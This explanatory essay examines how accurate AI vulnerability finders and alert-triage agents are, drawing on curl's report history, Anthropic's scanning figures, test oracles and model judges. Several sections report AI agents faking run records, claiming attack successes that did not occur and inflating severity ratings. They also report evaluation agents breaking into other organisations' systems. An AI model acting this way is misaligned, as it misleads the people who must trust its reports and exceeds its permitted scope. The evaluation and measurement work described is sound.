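*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer took no useful action after seeing it, even if the warning was correct. Google required checks that appeared during code review to keep such warnings below 10%. The company had learned from a week-long review in 2009 that developers may leave real bugs unfixed. Hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs and filed bug reports for 44%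 of them, but fixed only 16%, because many of the bugs were too unimportant to be worth fixing.

Both papers describe the experience of people who built such tools, so neither separates the effect of false alarms from other reasons to ignore a warning. They show that companies with a commercial interest in finding bugs accepted missing some real ones to keep their users. Those users were programmers with other work to do, not people hunting for vulnerabilities.

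### AI models on the alert queue

In recent tests, AI models triaging alerts also closed many that were about real attacks, even though models don't get bored.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a multi-stage attack. They gave AI agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack, and let the agents search the surrounding records before closing or escalating each alert. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The agents missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on the method.

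One cause was that the agents treated an empty search as a sign that an alert was harmless, though the search might have looked in the wrong place. When none of an agent's searches returned a record, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own answer made the results worse. One self-checking design corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 right ones.

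Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA from the same model. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed only seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and cost about 11 cents per alert.

The improvement in recall seems to come from how the first agent collected and recorded its evidence, and probably not from the debate between agents. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone caught as many attacks as the complete system. The other two agents mainly reduced the false alarms, from five to one. The researchers had adjusted the agents' instructions on other alerts from the same recording, which may have improved the results. But AIDA also caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording with different attack activity.

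Both recordings contained far more attacks than a real SOC sees. AIDA wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. At that rate, if only one alert in 10,000 were real, analysts would read about one alert in 85 instead of all of them, but by the base-rate formula, fewer than 1% of the alerts they read would be real.

A model that filters out false alarms can also filter out alerts about real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes two-day test runs in which a model cut false alerts from about 33 a day to about three. But the model also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence showed an attack, which left no alert in the analysts' queue for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks.

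*REFINE* (2026) presents another triage system. To avoid such losses, it is designed to improve accuracy only while keeping 100% recall. Any false alarm the system fails to close stays in the human queue.

Precision can be much higher when an AI agent looks for attacks within security incidents rather than in the raw stream of alerts. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, describe an agent that examines incidents for malicious activity that other tools missed. It raised new alerts for about 15% of the incidents it investigated. These alerts give analysts more to read, but most are real: customer feedback over 120 days put the agent's precision at 80.1%. Attacks are presumably much more common in these incidents than in the raw stream, which makes high precision easier to reach. Customers can grade only the alerts they receive, so their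 feedback doesn't measure how many attacks the agent missed.

There is less evidence on analysts who work with an AI assistant. Microsoft reported that, in a randomised controlled trial of its Security Copilot, experienced analysts with the assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. Ndichu and colleagues classify the trial as vendor or preprint evidence. Participants did short tasks such as analysing a script and summarising an incident, so the trial did not test whether AI help keeps people accurate hours into a queue of false alarms.

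### From alerts to bug candidates

A SOC alert is more urgent than a bug candidate. It also often comes with incomplete records, and the analyst usually can't reproduce the event. Someone reviewing a bug candidate can take a break, ask a colleague, or run the code to see what happens.

Findings about fading attention therefore apply only weakly here. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* similarly distinguishes vigilance experiments, in which the signal soon vanishes, from medical screening, in which the image stays until the expert moves on. But people miss rare cancers even in images that stay. More time does not necessarily eliminate this low-prevalence effect, although Caruso and colleagues mention earlier work in which forcing people to wait before answering reduced it.

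A reviewer who judges candidates by reading code will therefore probably become harder to convince as the false ones pile up. Nobody has measured this for vulnerabilities, but the laboratory figures give a rough idea of how much it could matter. If a reviewer wrongly rejected 30% to 40% of real vulnerabilities instead of 10%, confirmed findings would fall by 22% to 33%. In the earlier example with 100 checks, a drop in precision from 44% to 7.4% cut confirmed findings by 83% even with a perfect reviewer. Tired or sceptical reviewers would add to the loss from low precision, but most of it comes from the checks they spend on false candidates.

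Expectations matter less when reviewers run the code. If a test input causes a memory error, reviewers see it no matter how many earlier candidates were false. Expectations still affect which candidates reviewers test and how soon they give up. Reviewers can also make the same error just as easily as the agents that took empty searches as proof of innocence, because a test that fails to trigger a flaw doesn't prove that the code is safe.

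People checking candidate vulnerabilities need local knowledge in much the same way as network analysts do. A candidate can describe a dangerous pattern correctly and still be harmless. For example, the overflow in the hospital's photo library is harmless if only staff can write captions. A maintainer may know at once how people use the software, but an outside attacker may not, like an analyst who monitors a customer's network without seeing its plans. The attacker can sometimes make up for this by trying the flaw on a copy of the software.

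Distrust and workplace pressure are much less likely to limit attackers than defenders. Programmers who ignored Coverity had other duties, and SOC analysts work through a queue they did not choose. Maintainers flooded with bug reports are in a similar situation. An attacker who can earn money from a single working exploit has a strong reason to keep checking a tool's reports, and can drop a noisy tool without answering to an employer or a customer.

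The largest difference is how much harm a wrong rejection does. A defender who dismisses a real vulnerability leaves a hole in the software, while an attacker who does so loses one opportunity and may have others. A filter that wrongly rejects too many real findings for a SOC could therefore suit an attacker well.

The model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* closed about 90% of false alerts, but also between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. If an attacker's filter for bug candidates had the same error rates, it would cut the 999 harmless functions flagged in the earlier example to about 100, and the 80 real vulnerabilities to between 38 and 52. Checking 100 of the remaining candidates would then confirm about 30 real vulnerabilities, instead of seven without the filter.

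## How often are AI bug finders right, and by whose count?

The tool in the earlier examples was right 7.4% of the time, but that figure was calculated from invented inputs. Published precision for real AI bug finders ranges from about 5% to 97%. Better models explain part of that range, and much of the rest depends on who judges the reports and whether an ordinary bug counts as correct.

### One bug, a hundred attempts

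In spring 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found a vulnerability in its login code, and he used it to test o3, then a new OpenAI model. As he explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), he sent the code to the model 100 times, without tools or supporting software.

The model reported the known flaw in 8 runs, a false one in 28 and no flaw in 66. These counts add up to 102, so at least one is slightly off. Its precision was about 22%, or 8 of 36 reports. All eight correct reports described the same bug, so a reviewer who read all 36 would have confirmed one vulnerability. A reviewer who read them in random order and stopped at the first correct one would have read about four on average.

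Heelan then gave o3 a larger portion of the code. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but the output of another run described a similar vulnerability that he hadn't known about. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, but still thought researchers should work out how to use such a model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two older models did worse than o3 on the smaller test, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 finding the flaw in three runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

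Heelan knew this code well and could recognise the right answer when he saw it. Maintainers often have to work much harder to check reports from strangers.

### AI slop at curl

curl is a program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its security team judges the reports it receives, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes the results. They form an unusually long public record of how often outside reports are right.

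In a conference talk that Brockmeier (2026) covered in *Open source security in spite of AI*, Stenberg estimated that about one report in six used to describe a real vulnerability, but that only one in 20 or 30 did by early 2026. Lbath and colleagues put the share for 2025 at about 5%. One report from May 2025 looked credible and included debugger output, but the output was fake and curl did not contain the function the report described. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it. In a post that month, which Willison reproduced, he announced that curl would ban people who sent such "AI slop" and said the project had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help.

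The 5% figure measures what people sent to curl, and many of those people had checked nothing. Anyone could ask a chatbot for a vulnerability and submit the answer in the hope of a reward of $500 to $10,000. AI tools were already useful to more careful users. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg had used them to find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that two of that week's six reports were clearly slop, but that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

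curl stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It also left HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, but returned on 1 March without the rewards, according to *curl security moves again* (2026). By April the confirmed share was back to about 15% or 16%, although the number of reports had doubled again and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. These figures are Stenberg's, as summarised in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. People using AI had become about as reliable as curl's reporters were before AI.

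Ending the rewards probably helped less than better AI did. In early February, Stenberg thought the change "may not make much difference". In an informal poll, dozens of other open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, described the same trend as curl.

### Five findings, then forty-five

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at finding vulnerabilities that it gave access only to selected organisations. Someone with access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg the results, which he describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The AI-written report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", but only the model had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team confirmed one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already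 describes and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he thought modern AI tools were far better than older analysers. Five findings are too few to estimate the model's precision. curl was also a difficult target, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Each fix leaves fewer bugs for the next scan to find, so precision can fall even if the tool improves.

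By October, Stenberg considered the slop problem over. Two weeks before the scan he discusses in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), he wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. curl had received hundreds of reports in a few months, all made with some AI help. He called them accurate but much too wordy, and said many included a good demonstration of the problem. He thought AI, like human reporters, was still bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability.

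On 5 November Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 vulnerability reports at once. The maintainers confirmed five as low-severity vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 91% if all real bugs do. curl had recently raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the first figure might have been somewhat higher a few months earlier.

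The tool can still find important flaws despite such a low figure. In September it had found one in curl that the maintainers confirmed within hours and rated high severity, the project's first with that rating since October 2023.

### Figures above 70%

Other programmes report much higher precision than curl. XBOW, which makes an AI agent for testing web applications, submitted reports to many organisations through HackerOne in 2025. By June, they had judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submission, so the figure measures the agent and its human checkers together. Aikido Attack, a commercial agent open to any customer, was right 96% of the time when the security firm Doyensec assessed it in May 2026. In the maintainers' figures that Lbath and colleagues collected, wolfSSL has the highest share, at 97%.

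| Reports | Date | Number judged | Share judged right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All security reports to curl | 2025 | – | about 5% | curl's maintainers |
| XBOW | June 2025 | 886 | 72% | organisations that received the reports |
| All security reports to curl | April 2026 | – | 15–16% | curl's maintainers |
| Aikido Attack | May 2026 | – | 96% | a security firm |
| Anthropic's open-source programme | May 2026 | 1,752 | 90.6% | mostly six security firms |
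| Reports to wolfSSL | October 2026 | – | 97% | wolfSSL |
| Anthropic's open-source programme | November 2026 | 6,376 | 94.2% | six security firms |
| Anthropic's scan of curl | November 2026 | 45 | 11% (91% if any bug counts) | curl's maintainers |

The rows in the table cover different tools and sources of reports, so they do not show steady progress by one kind of tool. Anyone could submit the reports counted in the rows for all reports to curl, while a company chose what to submit in the XBOW row. Aikido Attack and XBOW look for flaws in running web applications, where an agent can often try an attack and see whether it works, while curl's maintainers have to decide whether odd behaviour in a library could ever harm the people who use it.

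How much checking slows an attacker depends heavily on which of these rates applies. A reviewer who checked 100 findings without error would confirm about 94 at Anthropic's latest rate but only 11 at the rate from its scan of curl. At the higher rate, checking would hardly slow an attacker beyond the time each check takes. At the lower rate, an attacker would need about nine checks to confirm each real vulnerability, and most of the vulnerabilities would be minor.

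### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's figures come from the largest of these programmes. Its models scan open-source projects for candidate vulnerabilities, and six security firms engaged by Anthropic try to reproduce some of them and decide whether they are real.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Mythos had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid. By 2 November, according to an Anthropic dashboard (2026), the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%).

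The increase isn't clear evidence of better precision, because the May figure covers only candidates that Mythos had rated high or critical, while the November figure covers every severity and includes findings from other Claude models.

Both figures also leave out candidates that nobody has reviewed. By November Claude had produced 37,966 candidates, and the firms had reviewed 17% of them. The reviewed candidates are not a random sample, because Anthropic prioritises findings of high and critical severity, so the precision of the rest could be higher or lower. If half of the unreviewed candidates were real, for example, overall precision would be 57%. The 94.2% also excludes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without outside review, some at the maintainers' request. Anthropic warns that these may include false positives.

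A finding can count as a true positive even if the maintainers have no use for it. Anthropic includes duplicates, which are real bugs that it later learns someone had already reported. It also includes "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to act on. Such a bug may affect code that normally never runs, or require an attack that the project does not try to prevent. Anthropic says it counts these because the firms give their verdict before the maintainers see the report. It adds that a firm can wrongly accept or reject a finding, and that the number of patches is a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

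This definition may explain how one company's tools can score 94% with security firms and 11% with curl. A firm could reasonably confirm a bug that curl's maintainers would call harmless, so the two figures may reflect different standards applied to similar output. An attacker's standard would probably be closer to curl's, since a harmless bug can't be used in an attack. Duplicates are an exception, because an attacker can still use a flaw that someone else has reported if users haven't installed a fix.

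Companies that scan their own code provide evidence that doesn't depend on the security firms. In the same May update, Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, compared with 22 from the earlier campaign with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered Mythos's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Mozilla and Cloudflare had little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in their own products. However, Anthropic chose these examples and doesn't report how many candidates either company rejected.

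### VulnCheck's objections

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of every finding it has reported or plans to report. In late summer 2026, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, counted 202 fixed findings in the ledger and 247 that Anthropic had withdrawn or marked as duplicates. Anthropic was claiming a true-positive rate of 91.4% at the time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, took the counts as a reason to doubt that rate and thought they fitted with Stenberg's experience of five findings that became one.

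The comparison is weaker than it looks. A withdrawn entry is not necessarily a false alarm, because Anthropic withdraws entries not only when it retracts a finding but also when the finding duplicates a known issue or an edit to the details creates a new entry, according to *About this dashboard* (2026). A missing fix isn't evidence of a false alarm either, since maintainers may not have got to the report yet. Anthropic's dashboard also listed 421 patched findings at the time, more than twice as many as the ledger. Garrity treats that mismatch as a separate fault, and it does make the company's totals hard to verify.

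Later corrections support his concern about duplicates. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, after discovering that many were duplicates. Garrity also identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, though these may have been real vulnerabilities when Claude found them.

His objection about severity is stronger. Of the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Mythos had also rated all 1,752 findings from May high or critical, but the security firms confirmed only 62.4% of them at that level.

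It's hard to say who is right about any single finding. Anthropic doesn't publish the measurements behind the ratings. Garrity criticised this omission in June in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Maintainers rate only some of the findings, usually when they publish an advisory, so the comparison largely excludes rejected reports. They also have reasons to give lower ratings, since a severe vulnerability means more urgent work. But the firms, which don't have to fix anything, also gave lower ratings than Claude.

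AI does find serious flaws, even though Claude exaggerates severity. Lbath and colleagues found that public vulnerability records crediting an AI system were rated high or critical about as often as other records from the same organisations. These records cover only flaws that someone confirmed and published, so they don't show how accurate Claude's initial ratings are. A reviewer who relies on those initial ratings to choose which candidates to check first will treat some less serious bugs as the most urgent.

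### A map of autonomy and correctness

Lbath and colleagues try to make such scattered results comparable by giving a pair of grades for each of four tasks: finding vulnerabilities, validating them, patching them and validating the patches. One grade is for how much of the task a system can do alone, and the other is for how often its results are right.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A0 | The system contributes nothing to the task. |
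| A1 | It advises a person, who performs every action. |
| A2 | It carries out steps that a person specifies. |
| A3 | It plans and runs the whole task, but a person sets up each target or helps when it gets stuck. |
| A4 | It completes the task on a given target without human intervention. |
| A5 | It chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods. |
| C0 | Most results are wrong, so the autonomy level does not count. |
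| C1 | Most results are right, but each is still worth checking. |
| C2 | Results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if nobody has published an expert rate. |
| C3 | Results meet the C2 standard on code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. |

The researchers also record who can use each system, from a developer's own staff to anyone who can download the model. They grade the evidence by whether it comes from the developer alone, includes details others can check, or has been independently confirmed.

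AI agents did most of the first sorting. The researchers collected 53,057 sources, and a small model ranked those that reported relevant results on real software. Claude agents then read the 1,100 most promising in full and had to support each grade with a quotation. For each task and level of access, two separate scoring runs proposed grades, and other agents argued for raising or lowering them. Two of the researchers checked every step of the resulting map and kept 128 dated steps, 85 of which rest on direct evidence from real software.

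When the two researchers first scored 16 parts of the map themselves, they agreed with the agents' autonomy level in only 10. They then wrote down their scoring preferences, and the agents scored everything again. This time the researchers agreed with the highest level in 15 of the 16 parts. Some of that agreement reflects the agents following the researchers' rules, so it is weaker evidence that the grades are right. The agents also ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and some of the most important grades concern Anthropic's own systems.

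According to the map, by 7 November 2026 agents had found and validated vulnerabilities without human intervention (A4) and with expert correctness (C2) at every level of access, including models that anyone can download. In 2024 language models mostly carried out single steps in a process that people had designed. XBOW reached A4 in June 2025, with most of its results right, and an agent for Android apps reached expert correctness that August. If XBOW is excluded because its staff had reviewed its reports, A4 also dates from August. In May 2026 Mythos reached C3, the highest grade for correctness. In July agents under evaluation at OpenAI chose their own targets and broke into other organisations' systems. This was graded A5, but only C1 for correctness.

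Disagreements about how to count correct findings also affect the grades for correctness. Lbath and colleagues accept the judgement of whoever received or independently reviewed the results, so Mythos's C3 grade rests largely on Anthropic's security firms, which confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings. Experts and fuzzers have examined curl's code for years, and its maintainers confirmed one of Mythos's five claimed vulnerabilities. One small project can't overturn the larger result, but if most maintainers judged as strictly as curl's do, Mythos might not earn C3.

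The map also records systems' best results on the targets their developers report, so an average user of the same model may do much worse. A C2 grade still allows about one wrong result in ten, and none of these grades shows how the checks work or how many real bugs the checks wrongly reject.

### The bugs nobody counts

Measuring recall on real software would require a complete list of its vulnerabilities, including those nobody has found. No such list exists for any large program in everyday use.

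curl shows how misleading a clean result can be. In May the Mythos report described extensive coverage of curl's code and found no flaws in how it handles memory. In October curl released fixes for 22 more vulnerabilities, among them the high-severity flaw, which was a memory error. Unless developers had introduced all of these since May, the scan had missed some. But even this doesn't give the scan's recall, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities are still in the code.

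People and earlier tools seem to have missed many bugs in older code. Lbath and colleagues looked at software where they could date the flawed code. Between July and October 2026, researchers reported serious bugs that were at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the monthly rate of the year before. Many of the bugs that today's tools miss may likewise stay hidden until better tools arrive.

Benchmarks avoid the problem by starting with bugs whose location the organisers already know. Some reproduce old vulnerabilities, and others insert new ones into real software. Researchers can then measure what share of these bugs a model finds, exploits or fixes. Heelan's experiment also used a known bug, which o3 found in 8% of runs.

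But a score on known bugs doesn't measure a model's recall on real software. Benchmark organisers can select only bugs that someone has already found or knows how to create, and these may be easier than the rest. They often also set up the program so that the model can run it and test its ideas. In some benchmarks the model receives a known vulnerability and only has to write an exploit, which doesn't test its ability to find vulnerabilities. A benchmark also can't measure false alarms in ordinary code if every target contains a bug. For these reasons, Lbath and colleagues treat benchmark scores only as supporting evidence.

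Without a figure for recall, nobody can calculate how many vulnerabilities a team would confirm if it could check everything.

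## Can a machine do the checking?

A program can check a candidate vulnerability in two ways. It can run the software and watch for the predicted damage, or it can have a language model read the code and judge whether the vulnerability is real. Observing the damage is stronger evidence, but many flaws cause no damage that a program can recognise. A model can read the code for any candidate, but it may misunderstand the code in the same way as the model that reported the flaw. Both methods also discard real vulnerabilities.

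### What a test oracle watches for

A test oracle, which automatically tests whether a proof of vulnerability worked, needs something definite to detect. For memory errors like the one in the hospital's photo library, developers build the software with added checks that stop it as soon as it uses memory it shouldn't.

For flaws that don't corrupt memory, the oracle can instead put a random string in a file that outsiders shouldn't be able to read. An AI agent then attacks the running software over a network. If the agent returns the string, the software must have leaked it, since nobody could guess it.

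If a fix already exists, the oracle can run the same input on the vulnerable and fixed versions. If only the vulnerable version fails, the input almost certainly triggers the flaw that the fix removed. This comparison works for benchmarks and old vulnerabilities, but not for newly reported, unfixed flaws.

These tests remove false candidates because no input can cause damage that the code prevents. If the photo library shortens every caption before copying it, an agent can try thousands of photos without causing a memory error, and the system eventually drops the candidate. The system also drops a real vulnerability if the agent runs out of time before finding the right input, can't set up the software the way its users do, or causes damage that the oracle doesn't check for.

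### Agents that report false success

The agent that writes the test is usually a language model, and models tend to report success whether or not they have achieved it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyPoC*, describe agents that submit tests that don't work or make up the record of a run. Their system therefore has one agent check the facts in a bug report, another write and run a test, and a third rerun the test and examine whether the result proves the bug.

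On 12 large systems, including Firefox and Chromium, AnyPoC rejected 9.7 times as many false reports as general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It also produced 37% more valid tests for true reports, so it was more precise without missing more real bugs. The researchers then gave it more than 2,000 unfiltered reports from a simple AI bug finder. This uncovered 121 new bugs, not all of them vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed 108 of the bugs and added 46 of the tests to their projects' permanent test suites. Pesoli and colleagues expect evidence from real runs to shorten each human check as well, because a reviewer no longer has to reconstruct the problem from a description.

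*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents judge their own attacks on test web pages, some vulnerable and some harmless. When the agents themselves decided whether an attack had worked, only 42% of the successes they claimed were real. With a simpler agent design, the figure was 19%.

Ulysses takes this decision away from the agent. The oracle and the target application run on a separate machine, and the agent can't see the planted secrets or fake the signals of a successful attack. Oke and colleagues give the precision as 100% "by construction", because the system reports only attacks whose effect the oracle has observed. That figure follows from the design and is not a measurement. The oracle also can't identify which flaw caused the effect, so it would accept a different vulnerability with the same effect. This could distort a benchmark score, but someone looking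 for any way in would still have a real vulnerability.

In exchange for this precision, Ulysses misses many real vulnerabilities. Oke and colleagues tried it on 25 real web applications, each with a published vulnerability. Ulysses proved 10 of the vulnerabilities when given the advisory, which names the affected component but not the method of attack, and four without it. In one application, Ulysses wrongly treated the vulnerable download as guarded because a component guards other downloads there.

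Oke and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the flaw, not verifying it. But a filter that kept only proved candidates would have discarded 15 of the 25 advisories (60%), even though all 25 were correct. The researchers ran each condition only once per application, so more attempts might have proved some of those 15.

### From 17,574 candidates to 510

In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) designed a system to find as many vulnerabilities as possible, even if it also flagged many false candidates, because they expected automatic tests to remove those. In software with 66 known vulnerabilities, its detectors flagged 64 of them, but in a list of 32,705 places that a human team could hardly use.

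Antiproof tests each reported flaw on two copies of the software. One copy contains added checks that crash it if the flaw breaks a security rule. The other is an ordinary installation, where the agent must demonstrate something useful to an attacker, such as running its own code, reading a protected file or getting past a login. Most of the automated tests for these abilities rely on planted secrets.

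In a scan of 50 widely used projects, the detectors produced 17,574 candidates. The system triggered a flaw for 1,212 of them (6.9%), and for 510 (2.9%) it demonstrated an ability that an attacker would gain. The researchers had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure, and these have so far led to 12 CVE numbers. The researchers do not report how many of the 100 they rejected, so the share of the 510 demonstrations that are valid is unknown.

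Nobody knows how many of the other 17,064 candidates were real, since a failed proof doesn't rule out a flaw. Antiproof triggered 180 flaws in the FreeBSD operating system but demonstrated what an attacker could gain in only three cases. The rest may be harmless in practice or useful to an attacker only when combined with other flaws, or the agent may have missed a way to exploit them.

People still had to inspect the oracles and test installations by hand. This work grows with the number of abilities and installations rather than the number of candidates, because one oracle can serve hundreds of candidates. But a mistake in a shared installation could produce the same wrong verdict for every candidate tested on it.

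### What a model judge keeps and discards

A model that judges candidates by reading the code, without running it, follows the code that each candidate describes, often across several files, and looks for a reason why the danger can't arise. It can reject the false report about the photo library if it opens the file with the function that shortens captions. It wrongly rejects a real vulnerability when it concludes that the code has protection it lacks, or mistakes a dangerous weakness for untidy programming.

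Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, measured both effects on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of them deliberately vulnerable. Four conventional scanners together flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best judge, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, reduced this to 6.3%, but it also dismissed 22% of the vulnerable programs it finished examining (314 of 1,411).

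Suppose a judge with these error rates filtered the flags from the tool in the earlier example, which raised 80 correct flags and 999 false ones. About 62 correct flags and 64 false ones would remain, so precision would rise from 7.4% to 49%. A team with 100 checks would then confirm about 49 vulnerabilities instead of seven. A team that could check every flag would do better without the judge, confirming 80 instead of 62.

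The share of real vulnerabilities that the judge wrongly dismissed depended heavily on the kind of flaw. In an injection flaw, the software treats text from an outsider as a command. The judge could trace that text through the code, and it dismissed at most 2.4% of the vulnerabilities in each injection category for which Xiong and Zhang give a figure. It dismissed 77% of the programs with weak encryption and 85% of those with weak hashing, a related technique for protecting data such as passwords. Recognising these flaws requires knowledge of which algorithms are weak, and Xiong and Zhang suggest that the judge sometimes classified them as mere departures from best practice.

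Results on real projects were mixed. Xiong and Zhang sampled 50 scanner alerts from Java projects and tried several combinations of model and agent software on them. The combination that recognised the largest share of false alarms, which used GPT-5, recognised 28 of 30 but also dismissed 12 of 18 real vulnerabilities. A more cautious combination, which used a DeepSeek model, dismissed none of the 19 real vulnerabilities but recognised only 12 of 31 false alarms.

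On 50 alerts from C and C++ projects, the Claude agent caught 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed one of 28 correct alerts. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 44% when it couldn't open other files. However, at least 12 of the 22 false alarms concerned only whether the program ever uses a certain variable, which is easier to settle than most questions about security.

### More than 80 agents and one test

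Several AI judges can all make the same mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, ten of them dedicated reviewers, endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaw would have let an outsider learn about a secret message by sending altered copies and comparing the library's responses. Then another agent, which had not seen the discussion, compiled the library and ran three test cases. The responses would have differed if the flaw were real, but they were identical.

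All the agents had relied on the same assumption, which was true of the original message but not of altered ones. Agarwal cites research by Kim and colleagues which found that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. Agreement among 80 similar agents is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among 80 independent ones.

After this failure, Agarwal required a practical test wherever the software could be run. In the final procedure, one agent argues that a candidate is a vulnerability while two others try to refute it. The opponents see only the claim, so the first agent's reasoning can't mislead them. Candidates that survive go through a larger round of argument, then a test, and finally a review by a critic from a different family of models.

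Over 31 days and seven targets, the procedure rejected about 135 of 171 candidates, or 79%. Agarwal estimated retrospectively that the first round of argument removed 63% of the candidates and the second removed 42% of those left, so most of the rejections came from reading. The critic from another model family removed about five more that had passed the earlier stages.

The agents also wrongly agreed to reject a real flaw in lcms2, a colour management library, because the smallest file that triggered it seemed to be 174 megabytes, too large for a plausible attack. Agarwal overruled them after an agent with a different task found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it, and the flaw received a CVE number.

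Tests can go wrong too. One test of the encryption library wolfSSL seemed to confirm a leak, but it had only detected a value that the test itself had calculated. Antiproof is meant to prevent this by requiring the evidence to come from the target software.

Agarwal ran the campaign alone, changed the procedure along the way and did not measure recall. The 79% therefore shows how much the procedure discards, but not how often it is right to discard something. Agarwal also did not test the parts of the procedure separately, so the campaign can't show how much the adversarial argument adds to a practical test.

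### How Mozilla checked Firefox

Mozilla, a large software maker, routinely uses automatic tests in its work on Firefox. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that it had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read high-risk code. The results were promising, but there were too many false alarms to use the method at scale.

When Anthropic sent its first batch of Firefox bugs in early 2026, Mozilla called in several engineering teams to validate and patch them, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla then built its own system on top of its existing fuzzing equipment.

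Engineers and automatic signals pick out parts of the code that deserve attention. The system assigns each file to an agent on a temporary virtual machine and tells it, in effect, that "there is a bug in this part of the code". The agent forms a theory about the bug, writes a test case and runs it. Telling the agent that a bug exists would invite false alarms if it only had to write a report, but the system discards any theory that the agent can't demonstrate with a test.

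The findings then enter Mozilla's normal process for security bugs. The company removes duplicates of known problems, triages the rest, and writes and tests the fixes. At first the agents used Claude Opus 4.6, and Mozilla's engineers watched them work and adjusted their instructions. Once this setup ran well, the engineers could replace the model with Mythos Preview, which was better at finding bugs, writing tests and explaining the results.

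Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs that Mythos found for Firefox 150 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla does not report how many findings its engineers rejected, but it would have struggled to fix so many bugs if they had needed to investigate a long list of suspected bugs without proof.

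The tests confirm that a bug exists, but not that it enables a complete attack. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits. It gives a memory error a high rating based on the symptoms reported by a detector called AddressSanitizer, and assumes that an attacker could exploit the error with enough effort. This saves time and reduces the risk of dismissing a dangerous bug. But one such bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website's code in a restricted process, or sandbox.

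Tests for sandbox escapes also assume that the attacker already controls the restricted process. To imitate this, the agent may alter Firefox's code inside that process. A successful test proves that the escape works, but not that an attacker could first take control of the process.

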